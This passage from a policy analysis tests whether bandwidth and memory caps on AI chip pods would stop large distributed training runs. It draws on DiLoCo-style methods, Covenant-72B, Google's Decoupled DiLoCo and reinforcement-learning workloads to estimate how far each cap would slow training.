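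Nous Research's Consilience is a less encouraging case. It has 40 billion parameters, and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, more than INTELLECT-1 was. Yet it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. Nobody trained the same model on a fast network for comparison, so the cause could be the compression method, the data or other choices.

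Covenant-72B is the largest of these models. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 groups took part at a time, each with at least eight B200s, and they synchronised every 30 steps. Their method, SparseLoCo, adds strong compression to DiLoCo. It divides the differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs

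64 × 14 = 896 bits,

compared with 131,072 bits for 4,096 uncompressed 32-bit numbers. This is a compression factor of 146. Error feedback saves the rest for later rounds.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison shows only that training over the internet can produce a respectable model of this size.

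Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, for a utilisation of 94.5%. They assume that each group could upload at 110 Mb/s and download at 500 Mb/s, but at those speeds communication would take longer than 70 seconds. At the stated compression, each group has to upload about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds. Downloading the contributions of 19 others would take about ten minutes, which would reduce utilisation to 67%. The real connections were probably faster than assumed. Even 67% would be tolerable for someone who had no better way to combine their chips.

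Google has gone furthest in training over slow links, using its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) reported that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gb/s, more than 20 times faster than ordinary synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 Gb/s, while ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s. Gemma 4 models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

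The new method also works on unreliable and mismatched hardware. A central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, so a broken or slow group does not delay the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues combined two generations of TPU in one run. Their synchroniser runs on ordinary processors, so someone using this method to link capped pods would not need an uncapped AI chip in the middle.

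### Testing the caps

The table compares the bandwidth that the 128-chip Llama pod needs in each direction with three caps. It includes a row for the savings achieved in Covenant-72B, where the groups synchronised 30 times less often and compressed their data 146-fold from 32-bit numbers. The 131 GB/s figure is for 16-bit numbers, so compression reduces it only 73-fold, and the total saving is 30 × 73, or about 2,200-fold.

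Each entry shows how many times as long training would take because of the cap, assuming that the chips keep computing while they communicate.

| Training method | Needed per pod | 1 GB/s per pod | 1 GB/s per chip (128 GB/s per pod) | 125 KB/s per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 131 GB/s | 131 | 1.02 | 1 million |
| 100 times fewer synchronisations | 1.31 GB/s | 1.31 | no delay | 10,500 |
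| Savings as in Covenant-72B | 60 MB/s | no delay | no delay | 480 |
| 100 times fewer, with 100-fold compression | 13.1 MB/s | no delay | no delay | 105 |

The per-chip cap fails even against ordinary training, which it slows by only 2%.

A cap of 1 GB/s for the whole pod would have been very effective against the training methods that developers used when BIS suggested it in October 2023. The first DiLoCo paper appeared the following month. Developers can escape the cap by cutting traffic between pods by a factor of 131. INTELLECT-1 cut traffic by a factor of 200 compared with 16-bit synchronisation at every step, and Google's simulation shows a factor of 236. The cap would be no more effective on BIS's larger example pod of 256 chips, which could hold two copies of Llama and combine their gradients internally, so it would have the same 131 GB/s to send.

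The last row assumes that the two savings factors can be multiplied. Pods that train alone for 100 steps drift further apart than pods that train alone for one, and their differences may not compress as well. Covenant-72B is the best evidence that the savings can be combined, but its combined factor of 2,200 is less than a quarter of the assumed 10,000. Epoch AI also cautions that many of these techniques are untested at scale or in combination.

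This uncertainty matters little for the 1 GB/s cap, which fails long before the savings reach 10,000, but it matters more for the 125 KB/s cap. That cap still slows training by a factor of 105 if the savings multiply fully, and by a factor of 480 if they stop at Covenant-72B's level. In the second case, a regulator could allow nearly five times as much bandwidth and still slow training by a factor of 105. New methods could also push the savings beyond 10,000.

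A cheater could avoid the delay by letting the pods keep training during each transfer and synchronise when it finished. At 125 KB/s, that would be every 18 hours, or about every 10,500 steps. This would reduce the model's quality, perhaps severely, judging by the results in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, where 1,000 steps between synchronisations were already too many.

Training over slow links could also get around adjustable caps, because an owner could use the allowance for unencrypted text to synchronise two clusters that each obey the cap.

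### Whether a copy fits in the pod

DiLoCo requires each pod to hold a complete copy of the model, with everything needed to train it. Depending on the method, that takes roughly 8 to 20 bytes of memory per parameter, not counting activations. This limits the size of the model:

| Pod | Memory | Largest model at 8 bytes | Largest model at 20 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 80 billion | 32 billion |
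| 8 B200s | 1.44 TB | 180 billion | 72 billion |
| 128 H100s | 10.2 TB | 1.3 trillion | 510 billion |
| 128 B200s | 23 TB | 2.9 trillion | 1.2 trillion |

Eight H100s cannot hold a training copy of Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3. A pod of 128 can hold Llama across the full range of 8 to 20 bytes per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 at up to 15. Small pods therefore offer real protection against DiLoCo, but they also restrict legitimate use. Running a model takes about one byte per parameter, so a pod just large enough to run a model can train one with a twentieth to an eighth as many parameters.

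A group of chips can train a model that needs more memory than the chips themselves have. Each group in Covenant-72B had eight B200s, with just enough memory to hold 72 billion parameters at 20 bytes each. SparseLoCo needs additional memory for error feedback, so the software kept that data in the server's ordinary memory during computation and swapped it with the optimiser's data to synchronise. Each round lasted 20 minutes, so the swap could be slow. A regulator who relies on memory limits therefore has to count the server's ordinary memory as well.

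An owner can also split a copy of the model across several pods, with some of the layers in each. The pods then have to exchange activations constantly, so whether this works depends on the cap. Suppose each 128-chip pod holds a part as large as Llama and processes about 20,000 tokens per second. For each token, a pod in the middle sends 16,384 numbers forward and as many back, or about 66 KB in total. A cap of 1 GB/s allows 15,000 tokens per second without compression, three-quarters of the full speed.

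Even eight-chip pods could do this. If each held 50 billion parameters of a larger model of the same width, it would process about 10,500 tokens per second and send 0.7 GB/s. At 125 KB/s, a pod could send the data for only about two tokens per second, or 200 with hundredfold compression. Limited memory therefore helps only when the bandwidth cap is already strict.

### How much many pods would lose

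Owners of capped pods would also need more computing as the number of copies grew. Suppose Meta's 16,000 H100s were divided into 62 pods of 256, each with 1 GB/s. By Epoch AI's rule, 62 copies need 2.2 times as much computing as a single copy, so a two-month run would take about four and a half months.

The factor of 2.2 could be too high or too low. Charles and colleagues found that larger models lose less, and Llama is over 150 times larger than the largest model behind the estimate. But in the 2023 experiments, going from 8 to 64 workers took eight times as much computing and improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Ordinary training also gets diminishing returns from larger batches, so not all of this inefficiency is due to DiLoCo.

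A factor of two or three would matter to a company in a commercial race, which would rather buy unrestricted chips, but much less to a government that wanted a forbidden model and had no other way to train it. Scher and Thiergart therefore aimed for a factor of at least 100.

### Why the published runs are small

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train, a seventh as many as DeepSeek-V3. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading models of the time. The largest active network, on which Covenant-72B was training, had about 1/300 of the computing power of a frontier data centre.

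The computation used for training over the internet has grown by a factor of about 20 per year since 2020, compared with about 5 for frontier training. At those rates, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI does not expect bandwidth to limit such runs soon, but it doubts that they can keep growing this fast because volunteers and small companies would have trouble assembling enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins, was the largest effort of this kind. At its peak speed, it would have needed 100 days to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train the leading models of 2023 but not those of 2025.

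This is reassuring about volunteers but is weak evidence about whether caps would work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, distinguishes large companies that combine several of their own sites from communities that train over the internet. A company or government with thousands of capped chips resembles the first group, because it already has the hardware and only needs to combine it. Scher and Thiergart expect that if governments banned large training runs, cheaters would secretly spread them over many sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each.

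Large companies have so far had little need for low-communication methods because they can buy fast connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run that trains a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites synchronise after every step, about every five seconds, through 4,800 km of optical fibre, which a signal crosses in 24 milliseconds. Each link would have to carry 6 million Gb/s, but the whole network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

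The plan depends on unrestricted bandwidth, so a cap would rule it out and give the owner a strong reason to develop low-communication training at frontier scale. The methods are unproven at that scale, but nobody has needed them there yet, so the lack of frontier-sized runs is only weak evidence that they would fail.

### Training that consists mostly of generating text

All these calculations concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now also use a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and only this last step produces gradients.

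Writing the attempts can take most of the chips' time, because a chip generates text one token at a time and often waits for data from memory, whereas it can process a finished text all at once. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to write attempts when it trained INTELLECT-2 from a model with 32 billion parameters. Those machines used four times as much computing as the ones that did the training, partly because the software discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score, since the model learned nothing from them.

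Suppose a cap confines the training part of a run to one pod. If the run uses four chips to write attempts for every chip that trains, four more pods can write attempts, and the run uses five times as many chips as the cap is supposed to allow. At nine to one, it would use ten times as many. The pods that write attempts don't exchange gradients; they send out text and occasionally receive updated parameters.

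A 128-chip pod running Llama generates about 17 KB/s of text, which fits under every cap in the table. Model updates are larger, but developers can send them while the pods keep writing with a version of the model that is two to five training steps old. At 1 GB/s, a new copy of Llama arrives in about 14 minutes.

The strict cap makes this much harder, because sending a copy of Llama at 125 KB/s takes 75 days. The operator could instead wait for one of the periods of high-speed loading that Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing every 48 hours. If the writing pods are updated only in those periods and must never be more than five steps behind, a run of 500 steps would take 200 days. Compressing the updates would shorten the run.

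Reinforcement learning also weakens caps that limit only outgoing data. Such a cap can block gradients, but it would hardly affect a pod that generates attempts, because that pod receives much more data than it sends.

The strict cap has even less effect on generating synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, because the model that writes it never changes. A hundred Llama pods generating 8,000 tokens per second each would produce a trillion tokens in about two weeks, with each pod sending only 17 KB/s. One more pod could then train a model with 10 billion parameters on all of it in another two weeks. Nearly 13,000 chips would have contributed to that model, and the cap would not have slowed any of them. The cap would still prevent the owner from using all those chips to train a model much larger than Llama.
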